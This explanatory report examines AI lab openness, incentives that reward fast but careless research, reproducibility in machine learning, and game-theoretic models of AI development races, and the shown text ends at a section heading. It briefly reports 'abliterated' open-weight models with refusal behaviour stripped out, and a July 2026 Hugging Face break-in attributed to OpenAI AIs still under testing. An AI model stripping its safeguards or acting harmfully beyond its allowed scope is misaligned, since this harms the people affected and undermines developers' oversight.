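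A company can have several reasons for withholding research, or offer only the most respectable one. DeepMind might have held back work on OpenAI's weaknesses to avoid helping attackers or to avoid a quarrel. Withholding a paper that shows Gemini performing worse than another model is harder to justify, because the paper would help customers choose and needn't give rivals a method to copy or help anyone cause harm.

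### Weights that nobody can recall

When a developer finds a fault in a closed model, it can change the model for every customer at once. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but anyone can keep using the old one. Nvidia and the other signatories acknowledge that released weights leave the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

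People already make such versions. Tom's Hardware describes "abliterated" models, from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse harmful requests. Supporters say these models help security researchers understand how AI behaves. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology at the University of Staffordshire, calls that claim plausible but thinks the dangers outweigh the benefits.

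Whether openness helps defenders more than attackers depends on how quickly each can act. Defenders who find a software flaw can sometimes repair it within days, so giving them a capable model early could prevent many attacks. Biology may be different. In his reply to the open letter, published by Anthropic, Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years even in the best case. If he is right, outside testing could not make up for releasing such a model by mistake, however many testers took part.

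Openness can also speed up rivals, as the publication of the transformer did for OpenAI. In some models of an AI race, full openness removes the race because nobody can keep a lead, but real developers share some things and hide others. The extra scrutiny from an open release therefore has to outweigh the faster pace it may cause.

Amodei denies wanting a ban on open-weight models and calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. The mandatory safety tests he supports would apply to both open and closed models, but open models would have a harder time passing. A closed developer can monitor its users and block the dangerous ones, while an open developer has to rely on safeguards that users may remove. This added difficulty puts open developers at a commercial disadvantage, but it reflects a real difference in risk.

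Outsiders could get some of the benefits of open weights without a public release. A developer could let researchers run experiments on a closed model's parameters on its own servers, where they couldn't take a copy, and could end the arrangement if something went wrong. But if the developer also chose the researchers and approved what they published, it would still control the scrutiny of its own model. Independent researchers would need a right of access that the developer couldn't withdraw over findings it disliked.

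## The view that research rewards favour speed over checking

Giving outside researchers access to a model helps only if they have good reason to check it carefully. Critics of academic incentives doubt that they do. University scientists have no product to sell, but they compete for jobs and grants, and the committees that award these tend to count publications and reward being first. If the critics are right, much of the problem would remain even if AI companies slowed down, because researchers would still gain more from a new result than from checking an old one.

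Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, show how strong this competition can be. Evolutionary biologists hired by the French research agency CNRS in 2005 had published 12.5 papers on average, and those hired in 2013 had published 22. Smaldino and McElreath argue that such pressure can spread careless methods through a field even if every scientist in it is honest.

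### How careless methods spread

Some laboratory methods lead to more publications than others. Students who publish more are more likely to get jobs and start laboratories, where they use the methods they learned. Other scientists also imitate successful laboratories. Over time, the methods that produce the most papers become normal, even if nobody chooses them for that reason. Smaldino and McElreath compare this to the evolution of giraffes, whose necks grew longer without any giraffe trying to stretch its neck.

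Producing many papers is a problem if it makes them less reliable. The share of positive findings that are true depends on *power* (the chance of detecting an effect that exists), the false-positive rate (the chance of detecting one that doesn't) and the base rate (the share of tested hypotheses that are true):

share true = (power × base rate) / (power × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)).

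Suppose scientists test 1,000 hypotheses, of which 100 are true, with a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The 900 false hypotheses give 45 positive results. With power of 0.8, the 100 true ones give 80, so 64 per cent of the positive results are true. With power of 0.24, the true ones give 24, and the share falls to 35 per cent.

Smaldino and McElreath found that average statistical power to detect small effects was 0.24 across 44 reviews of the social and behavioural sciences. Power did not improve between 1960 and 2011, although a well-known 1962 paper had urged psychologists to increase it. The base rate of true hypotheses, 0.1, is an assumption. Nobody can measure it accurately, and Smaldino and McElreath think it is much lower in many fields, which would make the share of findings that are true lower still.

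Weak studies persist because they need fewer participants. To detect a small difference between two groups with power of 0.8, a scientist needs about 390 people in each group. For power of 0.24, about 80 are enough. A laboratory can therefore run five weak studies with the same number of people as one strong study. On the assumptions above, the five weak studies would produce nearly three times as many positive findings as the strong one, but about two-thirds of them would be false.

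Smaldino and McElreath simulated 100 competing laboratories. In the simulation, journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones. After each round, one of the older laboratories closes, and the most successful of ten randomly chosen laboratories founds a new one, which copies its founder's methods with small random changes.

Each laboratory also has a level of effort, *e*, between 1 and 100. More effort reduces false positives but slows the laboratory down. If *W* is power, the false-positive rate is *W*/(1 + (1 − *W*)*e*), and the chance of starting a study in any round is 1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*. With power of 0.8 and a base rate of 0.1, these equations give:

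| Effort *e* | False-positive rate | True findings per 100 rounds | False findings per 100 rounds | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 5% | 5.0 | 2.8 | 64% |
| 15 | 20% | 6.1 | 13.8 | 31% |
| 1 | 67% | 8.0 | 60.0 | 12% |

In Smaldino and McElreath's model, the least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as many findings as the most careful one. It also makes more true discoveries, because it runs more studies, but readers can't tell which of its findings are true. When the researchers held statistical power constant and let the laboratories' effort evolve, effort fell and false findings became more common.

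Replication slowed the decline in effort but didn't stop it. In one set of simulations, half of all studies were replications, and a laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what it had gained by publishing. Effort still eventually fell to its lowest level, because some careless laboratories always avoided detection and others copied them.

An error in the paper's program made it ignore any changes laboratories made to how often they replicated studies. Smaldino and McElreath published a correction in 2023, seven years after the paper, and said that their conclusions still held. The error doesn't affect the simulations with a fixed replication rate, such as the one in which half of all studies were replications.

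Other assumptions lead to better outcomes. Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, let laboratories put effort into theory, which uses some of their resources but helps them choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. Careful work then evolves again, and false positives fall to a technical minimum even without replication. Journals could also change what they reward. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection* discusses registered reports, in which a journal reviews a study's plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the result. Negative results are much more common in such reports than in the rest of the literature.

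### Evidence from protein structures

A simulation can show only that competition could make research worse. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, examined whether it has done so in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They used more than 20,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that records when scientists collected their data and when they deposited the finished structure.

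Hill and Stein also measured quality by combining three scores from the archive: the resolution of the experimental data, how well the structure fits data the scientist had set aside, and how many of its bond angles are implausible. These scores measure how well a scientist solved the structure, regardless of how important or famous the protein is.

Hill and Stein counted a project as a race if a second team had already deposited a structure of a nearly identical protein when the first team's structure came out. But scientists hurry because they fear a rival, whether or not one exists, and the archive doesn't record that fear. So Hill and Stein also estimated each protein's *potential*, meaning how often other scientists would cite its structure. They based the estimate on facts known in advance, such as which organism the protein came from and how many papers had already discussed it. Proteins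 with more potential should attract more rivals.

Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of potential with those at the 10th. About 6 per cent of the low-potential projects were races, and the figure was almost 4 percentage points higher for the high-potential ones. Scientists finished the high-potential projects two and a half months sooner, and the quality of those projects was 0.7 standard deviations lower. So scientists did worse work on the proteins that mattered most to other scientists. The quality gap was still about 0.5 standard deviations among projects led by the same person, so careless researchers choosing popular proteins can't explain all of it.

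The quality gap might arise because important proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for the proteins' size reduced the gap by only about 10 per cent, but size doesn't capture every difficulty. Hill and Stein therefore looked at structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded to solve a wide variety of proteins. These groups published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures, compared with 83 per cent for other scientists, so they had less reason to worry about coming first.

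Quality fell by only about 0.26 standard deviations in the genomics groups, less than it should have if difficulty were the whole explanation. These groups also spent slightly longer on high-potential proteins, while other scientists spent less time on them. After subtracting the pattern in the genomics groups, Hill and Stein attribute to competition a quality loss of 0.4 standard deviations and a speed-up of more than four months.

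This is good evidence of cause and effect, though nobody assigned proteins to the two groups at random. The genomics groups worked on smaller and less studied proteins, and the comparison assumes that hidden difficulty rises with potential equally in both groups. In a supporting experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project. Those told that a rival was probably working on it expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 months for those told that a rival was unlikely. Their planned quality checks differed much less, by 3.4 per cent, but scientists may be reluctant to admit that they would skip checks.

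The genomics groups also deposited their structures more than a year sooner on average, partly because they seldom wrote papers about them. Scientists can therefore share results quickly and still work carefully when their careers don't depend on being first.

*Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) found that teams beaten to a protein structure were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish. A modest penalty seems to be enough to make researchers hurry.

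Later work repaired about three-quarters of the lost quality. But the first improvement took 3.1 years on average and usually required a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeat experiments have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

### Does the same happen in AI research?

Hill and Stein extended their survey to other fields, including ecology, optics and social psychology, and found similar effects in most of them. They didn't survey computer scientists. By their reasoning, though, a field will behave like structural biology if researchers agree on which problems matter, lose something by finishing second, and do better work when they take longer.

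AI research probably meets the first two conditions. Everyone can see from public benchmarks which scores to beat, and a method that appears just after a better one gets little attention. The third is less certain, because a researcher can often repair a rushed experiment on a small model by running it again, without growing new protein crystals. But retraining a frontier model can cost many millions of dollars.

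The formula for true findings is also harder to apply to machine learning, where a paper usually reports that one method scores higher than another, and nobody knows the base rate or the false-positive rate for such claims. But luck can still produce false findings. If a researcher tries 10 useless changes to a model, each with a 5 per cent chance of seeming to help, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will seem to help. If the researcher reports only that one, the effective false-positive rate is 40 per cent, which would reduce the share of true findings in the earlier example from 64 to 18 per cent.

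In the 2018 paper *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained that machine-learning papers presented speculation as explanation, used mathematics to impress readers, and borrowed words from human psychology that made systems sound more capable than they were. They said papers also failed to identify why a method worked, and might credit a new design for a gain that came from adjusting the model's settings more carefully. They suspected that the field's rapid growth, a shortage of experienced reviewers and poor incentives were partly responsible, and that reviewers excused weak arguments when the results were strong.

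In *Winner's Curse?*, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google wrote in the same year that rigour might not have kept up with empirical progress. A paper had a better chance of publication if its method beat earlier ones than if it explained something. They wanted researchers to tune older methods as thoroughly as their own, remove parts of a new method one at a time to see which mattered, and report where it failed.

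Both papers cited a case from language modelling. Researchers had published a series of new designs that seemed to beat the LSTM, a type of neural network from 1997. When a team at DeepMind and Oxford tuned the settings of all the models properly, the LSTM performed best. The earlier researchers had reported real scores but wrongly credited them to the new designs.

Experienced insiders wrote these two papers and chose their own examples, so the papers don't establish how common the problems were. They show that people in the field were complaining about shallow understanding four years before ChatGPT set off the present commercial race, which supports the view that the problem can arise without such a race. Still, companies already employed many of the leading researchers in 2018, so commercial influence was not entirely absent.

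*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer model that includes reviewers. Authors choose between exploratory research and lower-effort work designed to get accepted, and reviewers choose between careful and superficial assessment. Low-effort papers increase the reviewers' workload, which makes superficial reviewing more attractive, and superficial reviewing makes low-effort papers more rewarding. If *y* is the share of superficial reviews, the advantage of writing a low-effort paper is *α* + *βy*. With invented values of −1 for *α* and 4 for *β*, low-effort papers become more rewarding than exploratory research once more than a quarter of reviews are superficial.

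Liu and colleagues warn that, under some conditions, the research community can settle into either careful or careless habits and stay there, so a small reform may fail where a larger one would succeed. They do not forecast that this will happen, and their numerical examples use illustrative values. Whether AI conferences are close to such a tipping point depends on how well peer review now works.

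### Can fast research correct itself?

The statistician David Donoho views fast research much more favourably. In *Data Science at the Singularity* (2024), he attributes the rapid progress of machine learning to "frictionless reproducibility", in which researchers share their data and working code and compete for the best score on a common task. Someone who reads about a method can download the code, run it, change one part and see whether the score improves.

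If Donoho is right, checking needs no separate reward, because researchers check a method whenever they build on it. This would remove an important obstacle in Smaldino and McElreath's model, where a replication takes time that a laboratory could spend on a new finding worth twice as much. Priority also encourages scientists to disclose their results, since they get no credit for a discovery that nobody knows about. Companies that hold back research for commercial reasons have the opposite incentive.

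An independent repeat can be very informative. In the example with power of 0.8, 64 per cent of positive findings were true. One repeat of the same kind raises that share to 97 per cent among findings that pass and lowers it to 27 per cent among those that fail. With power of 0.24, passing raises the share from 35 to 72 per cent, but failing lowers it only to 30 per cent, so scientists learn almost nothing from a failed repeat. McElreath and Smaldino (2015) argue more generally, in *Replication, Communication, and the Population Dynamics of Scientific Discovery*, that the factors that make first findings unreliable also make replications unreliable.

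Rerunning shared code is often not an independent check. If test questions have leaked into the training data, everyone who runs the code will get the same inflated score. Shared benchmarks did help researchers discover that the LSTM had been underrated, which supports Donoho's view. But someone first had to retune the old design, and people who only wanted to beat the latest score had little reason to do that. Fast sharing is therefore better for confirming a method's score than for explaining it.

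Even when somebody finds a mistake, the correction may not spread. Schaeffer, Kazdan, Donoho and colleagues (2025) propose that machine-learning conferences create a section for refutations and critiques, because the largest ones generally have no official way to correct a published paper. They describe a researcher who discovered that a new training method had looked better than an older one only because its developers had tuned the older one badly. He reported this on Twitter but never wrote a paper about it, because he thought the field wouldn't value one.

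Another example from Schaeffer and colleagues is a formula that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 for how far a model's answers shift when it picks the best of several attempts. Other researchers used it to study what happens when developers optimise a model too heavily for an imperfect scoring system. The formula turned out to give only a loose upper limit, and Schaeffer's group knows of no attempt to redo those studies with the correct calculation. Donoho's support for the group's proposal suggests he doesn't think sharing code and data is enough by itself.

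Developers often don't share their frontier models. Outsiders can see a closed model's benchmark scores, but they can't rerun its training or remove one part of the method to see what changes.

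## When the race models predict hurry and when restraint

People who disagree about racing often disagree about what a developer will do when a rival slows down. It might slow down too, carry on, or speed up to take the rival's place. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, developers that are close in capability give up safety to get ahead of each other. Economists have since built models in which developers can also respond to one another over time, split their computing power between speed and safety, or drop out. In some of these models, no company gains by leaving the race, while in others even companies that care only about profit hold back. The results differ because they rest on different assumptions about the prize for coming first, the danger, and how much rivals can see.

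### Why more firms can mean less safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of building AGI first, while putting more into safety delays its AGI but makes it less likely to cause a catastrophe.

They find that if more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and less on safety. An invented example shows one way this can happen. Suppose a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. If one of two equal firms goes 10 per cent faster, its chance rises from 50 to 52.4 per cent, a relative gain of 5 per cent. If one of ten equal firms does the same, its chance rises from 10 to 10.9 per cent, a relative gain of 9 per cent. A firm with many rivals also benefits less from its own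 safety work, since another firm will probably build the AGI.

When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though whoever builds AGI can expect to lose by it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the others, that every firm loses 300 in a catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent whoever wins. The winner can expect 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 300 = −60, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that lets a rival win can expect −120, so if it can't stop the others, it does better by trying to beat them. Dziuda gives the same reason in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, saying that a catastrophe would also hit firms that had stayed out of the race, so they may as well try to win.

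This would explain why some executives warn about AI, build it anyway and ask for regulation. A rule that binds every firm could give each a better outcome than −60. As with the employees' letter, though, a wish to hold back challengers would explain the lobbying just as well.

The critical number also matters for policies that limit chips or computing power. In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also makes the AGI more dangerous when there are many firms, but safer when there are few, probably because a firm that stands to gain from winning will spend some of the extra resources on protecting that gain. According to the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, Dziuda therefore favours policies that limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. But a government would need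 to know whether its industry was above or below the critical number, which depends on how firms value winning and how likely a catastrophe is.

### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result by letting firms watch and respond to each other. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed), and can change it at any time. As in Carlsmith's model, people can handle AI safely only up to a threshold of capability. Here that threshold rises at a constant speed *g*, slower than full speed.

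There is no danger as long as both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm passes it, there is a *hazard*, a chance per unit of time of a disaster, given that none has occurred yet. The hazard stays the same or rises as the firm gets further above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Each firm's profits grow at *α* times its own speed minus *β* times its rival's speed. Because *α* is larger than *β*, both firms earn more when both advance. They can race at full speed or pace, which here means moving up together with the threshold at speed *g*.

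The simplest case has a constant hazard *λ* above the threshold. Two costs then decide what the firms do:

- If both firms pace, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).
- If one firm slows to speed *g* while its rival keeps racing, it gives up (1 − *g*)*α*. This is more, because the rival's progress still cuts into its profits.

Fudenberg and Koh use *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5 in one example, which makes these costs 0.5 and 1. The unit of time is arbitrary, so only the comparison with the hazard matters:

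| Hazard | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Between 0.5 and 1 | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Above 1 | Pacing, because a leader would slow down for a while even against a rival that always races |

In the low-hazard region, the firms lose less from the danger than they would from slowing down, even if both slowed. The model's firms count only their own lost profits, so they may accept a danger that society considers far too high. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms which cared about some of the wider harm would find it easier to pace.

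The middle region is an assurance game. When the hazard rises with distance but has the same effect on a racing firm's profits as a constant hazard of 0.9, two level firms can each expect 0.400 per unit of starting profit if both pace and 0.345 if both race. A firm with a small lead can expect only 0.340 if it slows down while its rival races and starts racing again once the rival catches up. That is slightly less than it could expect from racing all along, so it will race if it expects its rival to race.

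Firms give up less by pacing when safety research is faster. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, both cutoffs fall by half, to 0.25 and 0.5. Firms facing a constant hazard of 0.4, which could only race before, can now settle into pacing. More patient firms are also more likely to pace when the hazard rises with distance above the threshold, because they give more weight to the greater danger later in a race. But if the hazard grows in proportion to that distance, firms may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as capability can.

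Restraint also needs to start early. If the threshold is far below the leader's capability, the leader races forever, even against a rival that would cooperate, because pausing would mean a long wait without growth while its existing AI remained dangerous. This is a problem for the strategy of racing until AI becomes dangerous and then using up the lead, since the leader may by then be so far above the threshold that slowing down is no longer in its interest.

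### When more danger does not deter

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a higher hazard makes firms more careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It describes a "suicide region", in which firms deploy AGI as fast as they can even though they expect to lose by doing so, and finds that this region grows as catastrophic risk rises.

In the example with a winner's prize of 100, for instance, if the cost of a catastrophe rises from 300 to 500, the winner's expected payoff is −140 and each loser's is −200. Everyone is worse off, but winning is still better than losing by 60, as before. The higher cost doesn't deter anyone, because no firm believes it can avoid that cost by holding back.

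In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can sometimes hold back because its rival may do the same. The firm in second place also keeps earning money, whereas *Strategic Preemption* assumes the winner takes almost the entire prize. A warning about AI could therefore slow companies that expect others to respond to it, but have little effect on companies that expect to lose everything if they come second.

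*Strategic Preemption* finds that well-designed liability rules would deter unsafe deployment even when the harm is existential. Verifying what firms are researching would slow most of the race, but could make it less stable near the end, when one firm might try to pull ahead of the others.

### What hidden models do to restraint

Developers use their newest AI systems internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add this to their race model as a fixed delay between building an AI and deploying it. A firm that secretly races during the delay builds a lead before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't catch up.

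Hidden progress makes no difference when the hazard is low, since the firms would race anyway, or when it is high enough to make each firm hold back whatever the other does. In between, firms can pace only if the delay is short enough. With the numbers above, the longest delay that still allows pacing is about seven times as long at a constant hazard of 0.9 as at 0.6. Transparency therefore matters most when the danger is only just large enough to make restraint worthwhile.

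This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing rivals' capabilities usually makes a race more dangerous. But in their model, each team chooses its level of safety once and can't react later, so a team that learns a rival is close can only cut its own safety in advance. Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep adjusting, so a firm has less reason to speed up if it knows its rival would notice. Visibility can help if companies have time to respond to what they see, and may do harm if the race is nearly over.

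Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by tracking progress inside companies. This would work only if rivals learned what the evaluators found. An evaluator who reports only to the company might improve the company's safety, but competitors still wouldn't know how much progress it had made.

Their model also assumes that an AI causes no harm before its developer deploys it. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows that this can be wrong, because OpenAI was still testing the AIs responsible. If undeployed AIs are dangerous too, racing in secret is probably less attractive to a company than the model implies, but more dangerous for everyone else.

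### Eighteen months or 69

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much longer development would take if companies could agree to slow down. The estimate covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field.

Three developers each choose a fixed share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A larger share gets them through the takeoff sooner and improves their odds of winning a commercial prize, but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe caused by any of them wipes out what all three stand to gain. Gan compares a race with a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone:

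| | Share of computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

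The common rule maximises the developers' joint profits, so this gap doesn't depend on their caring about anyone else. Each extra month of delay lowers the value of what they stand to gain by 0.25 per cent, because they get it later. Under the common rule, they accept another month if it reduces their total hazard by at least that much.

A racing developer accepts another month only if that month reduces the hazard by about 8.3 per cent, 33 times as much as the common rule requires. It counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, which triples the required reduction to 0.75 per cent. The risk of losing the prize to a faster rival adds another 7.5 percentage points.

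Small cuts in research buy little time. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of the computing power used, so a developer that cuts its share soon has more computing power to make up for it. If *x* is the percentage spent on capability research, the takeoff lasts *T* months, where

2^(*T*/12) = 1 + √(50/*x*) × (2^1.5 − 1).

The model gives a takeoff of 18 months if developers spend 50 per cent of their computing power on research, and only 22.1 months if they spend 25 per cent. To stretch the takeoff to 69 months, they have to cut that share to 0.06 per cent, which is almost a halt. So Gan's long takeoff depends on a much stricter rule than most people mean by slowing down a little.

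One developer can't achieve much by itself. If it cuts its share to 0.06 per cent, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is about a quarter of the reduction the common rule achieves. By Gan's formula, the other two would finish after about 20 months instead of 18. If the cut is small, rivals slow down when the prize is large compared with the rest of what they stand to gain, and speed up when it is small.

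More safety work can also lead developers to race harder, which reduces its benefit. If all three developers raise the share of their computing power used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, they put all the rest into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. Under a common rule, the same share for safety brings it down to 4 per cent. This is why Gan doesn't expect the White House Accord, which calls for safety audits but doesn't limit the pace of development, to slow the race.

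### How full openness removes the race

Gan finds that developers would also slow to the pace they would choose under a common rule if they all published every advance in capability immediately. They would then work from the same knowledge, so none could get ahead by racing. Each would also bear the full danger of its own research, because its discoveries would make every developer's AI more powerful.

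This gives advocates of openness a different argument from the one about extra testers. It also helps reconcile their position with Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that more competitors make a race riskier. In Gan's model, having many developers is dangerous if they keep their advances to themselves, but not if they share everything.

Releasing a model's weights falls well short of that, since the developer may already be training a better model. Even a short delay before publication restores part of the advantage of being first. Published advances also reach developers in other countries, which Gan leaves out. No developer has a reason to be the first to share, because it would give up its lead while its rivals kept theirs.

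### How far to trust the numbers

The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan describes them as illustrative. He also assumed that racing developers would spend 50 per cent of their computing power on capability research, and adjusted the strength of the contest in the model to produce that figure. The model shows how much companies would slow down under a common rule if they raced this hard, but it can't show that they do.

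If takeoff is less dangerous, so that racing carries a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 75 per cent, the common rule reduces that chance to about 4 per cent. The contest for the prize then explains 44 per cent of the difference between those two risks, compared with 65 per cent in the original case. Both shares are averages over the two orders in which Gan can remove the contest and the shared hazard.

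In some cases Gan can't make the model fit. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest leads developers to settle on 50 per cent. With the original strength of contest and a takeoff of nine or 12 months, they spend 95 per cent, so a short takeoff doesn't necessarily slow them down. The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, because impatience and the shared hazard are then enough to push developers past 50 per cent without any contest. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, below that limit, but argues that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

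Developers in this model also choose one research share and keep it for the whole takeoff, so they can't punish a rival that speeds up or reward one that slows down. The model leaves out revenue from customers during the takeoff. Gan's paper is an unreviewed preprint, and he used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the simulations, though he says he checked all the output. The direction of his results is more reliable than the number of months.

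### An experiment with people

All these models assume that companies calculate their best strategy. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied what people do in a race by analysing the choices of 338 participants recruited online. The participants played in pairs, each running a company and choosing Safe or Unsafe development in every round.

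Choosing Safe moved a player's company forward by one step, and choosing Unsafe moved it one and a half. A player who chose Safe earned 1 point if the rival did too and 0.6 if the rival chose Unsafe. A player who chose Unsafe earned 2.4 points against a Safe rival and 2 against an Unsafe one. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so races averaged nine rounds. The player whose company was further ahead at the end won 100 points, or each player got 50 if the companies were level.

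The winner, or both players in a tie, then faced a risk of losing everything they had earned. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group, and a player who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced half the maximum. These are the points a player could expect in a nine-round race:

| | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always choose Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
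| One chooses Unsafe once, the other never does | 109 for the first | 103 for the first | 99 for the first |
| Both always choose Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

Two players who both raced at the highest risk would lose most of their potential payoff. But a single Unsafe round was enough to win against a rival that never responded, and it was almost as tempting at 90 per cent risk as at 10 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before collecting the data that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent. They found no significant difference. They also expected people more willing to gamble to choose Unsafe more often, but this didn't happen either. The level of risk may have mattered so little because, as the table shows, it hardly changed the reward for getting just ahead of a careful rival.

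Further exploratory analysis showed that players responded to their rivals. If a player was level with a rival and had just chosen Safe, an Unsafe choice by the rival raised the odds that the player would choose Unsafe next by more than 80 per cent. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often than those who were ahead.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this was only just statistically significant, and wasn't significant when the analysis left out players' first moves. The effect of a lead also depended on what the player had done in the previous round. The response to a rival's last move was more consistent.

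Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people take more risks in a race than they would alone. Players' carelessness could destroy only their own earnings, so the experiment also doesn't test whether a shared danger makes people hold back, which is the main claim of Fudenberg and Koh's model. The experiment does support the idea that unsafe behaviour can spread from one competitor to another.

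A follow-up, *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), had language models play the same game. People chose Unsafe in 56 per cent of the first five rounds, compared with 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 33 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 83 per cent for Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Most of the models also behaved much more uniformly than people did. In a separate check, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time. The findings, which Pham and colleagues call exploratory, are a poor guide to how companies behave.

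### Which assumptions fit the industry?

The models that predict the hardest races assume a large and lasting prize for coming first. The prize is large, but so far it hasn't lasted, since a new model typically overtakes the leader on Epoch AI's index within weeks. Companies in second or third place still attract customers and investors. This is closer to the continuing profits Fudenberg and Koh describe than to a prize only the winner gets. In Gan's model, making the contest half as decisive reduces the research share from 50 to 8 per cent and lengthens the takeoff from 18 to 29 months.

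But companies act on the prize they expect. If a developer believes that automated AI research will soon give the leader a permanent lead, it has a reason to race now, even if that belief is wrong. The prize could also become more lasting as AI becomes more dangerous, which would make restraint harder when it matters most.

A disaster in which AI escaped human control would hurt every developer, which is the assumption in the race models. Smaller accidents have affected developers less evenly. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI paused some training while its competitors could carry on, which is closer to the private risk in the experiment. Governments can spread the consequences to other developers, as US officials did when they delayed GPT-5.6 after acting against Anthropic's models.

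Real companies also disagree about how large the danger is, whereas both firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model know the hazard. Suppose one firm in their example believes the hazard is 0.9 and the other believes it is 0.4. The second firm expects to do better by racing, whatever its rival does, so the first can't persuade it to pace by promising to cooperate. If the danger is real, better evidence about it could change the second firm's mind. Scrutiny can therefore affect whether companies race, as well as how safe their models are.

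Rivals can see each other's released models and test scores, but not how capable their internal models are or how fast they are improving. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing may break down in this situation. More than two companies are also near the frontier, some of them in China, and a firm that slows down has to trust all of them.

### The measurement that would decide

The models make different predictions about what rivals do after one developer slows down:

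| Model | What rivals do |
|---|---|
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Slow down, if they believe the developer's commitment |
| Fudenberg and Koh, low hazard | Keep racing, even after they draw level |
| Fudenberg and Koh, intermediate hazard | Race until they draw level, then either pace or keep racing |
| Fudenberg and Koh, high hazard | Race until they draw level, then pace |
| Gan | Reduce their research share from 50 to 35 per cent, if the developer almost stops |

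To choose between the race models, researchers would need to know what share of its computing power each company uses to make its AI models more capable. They would need this data from several months before one company slows down until after the others have caught up. If they stopped collecting it too soon, they could mistake a company that was still catching up for one that would never cooperate. Release dates can't replace this data, because an AI model released during a rival's slowdown may have finished training before the slowdown began.

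Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 was probably too short for such a test. With a longer slowdown, embedded evaluators could collect the figures from several companies and publish them in a form that protected trade secrets. They would have to rule out other causes, such as a chip shortage that slowed everyone at once. They would also need to measure how much rivals slowed, because in Gan's model a cut from 50 to 35 per cent delays them by only about two months.

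## Whether testing before release has become shorter and shallower

Outsiders have reports of how long testers spent with new models before release, but not the figures on computing power that would show how hard each company is racing. The reports cover only a few models, nearly all from OpenAI, and most come from anonymous sources.

### From six months to a few days

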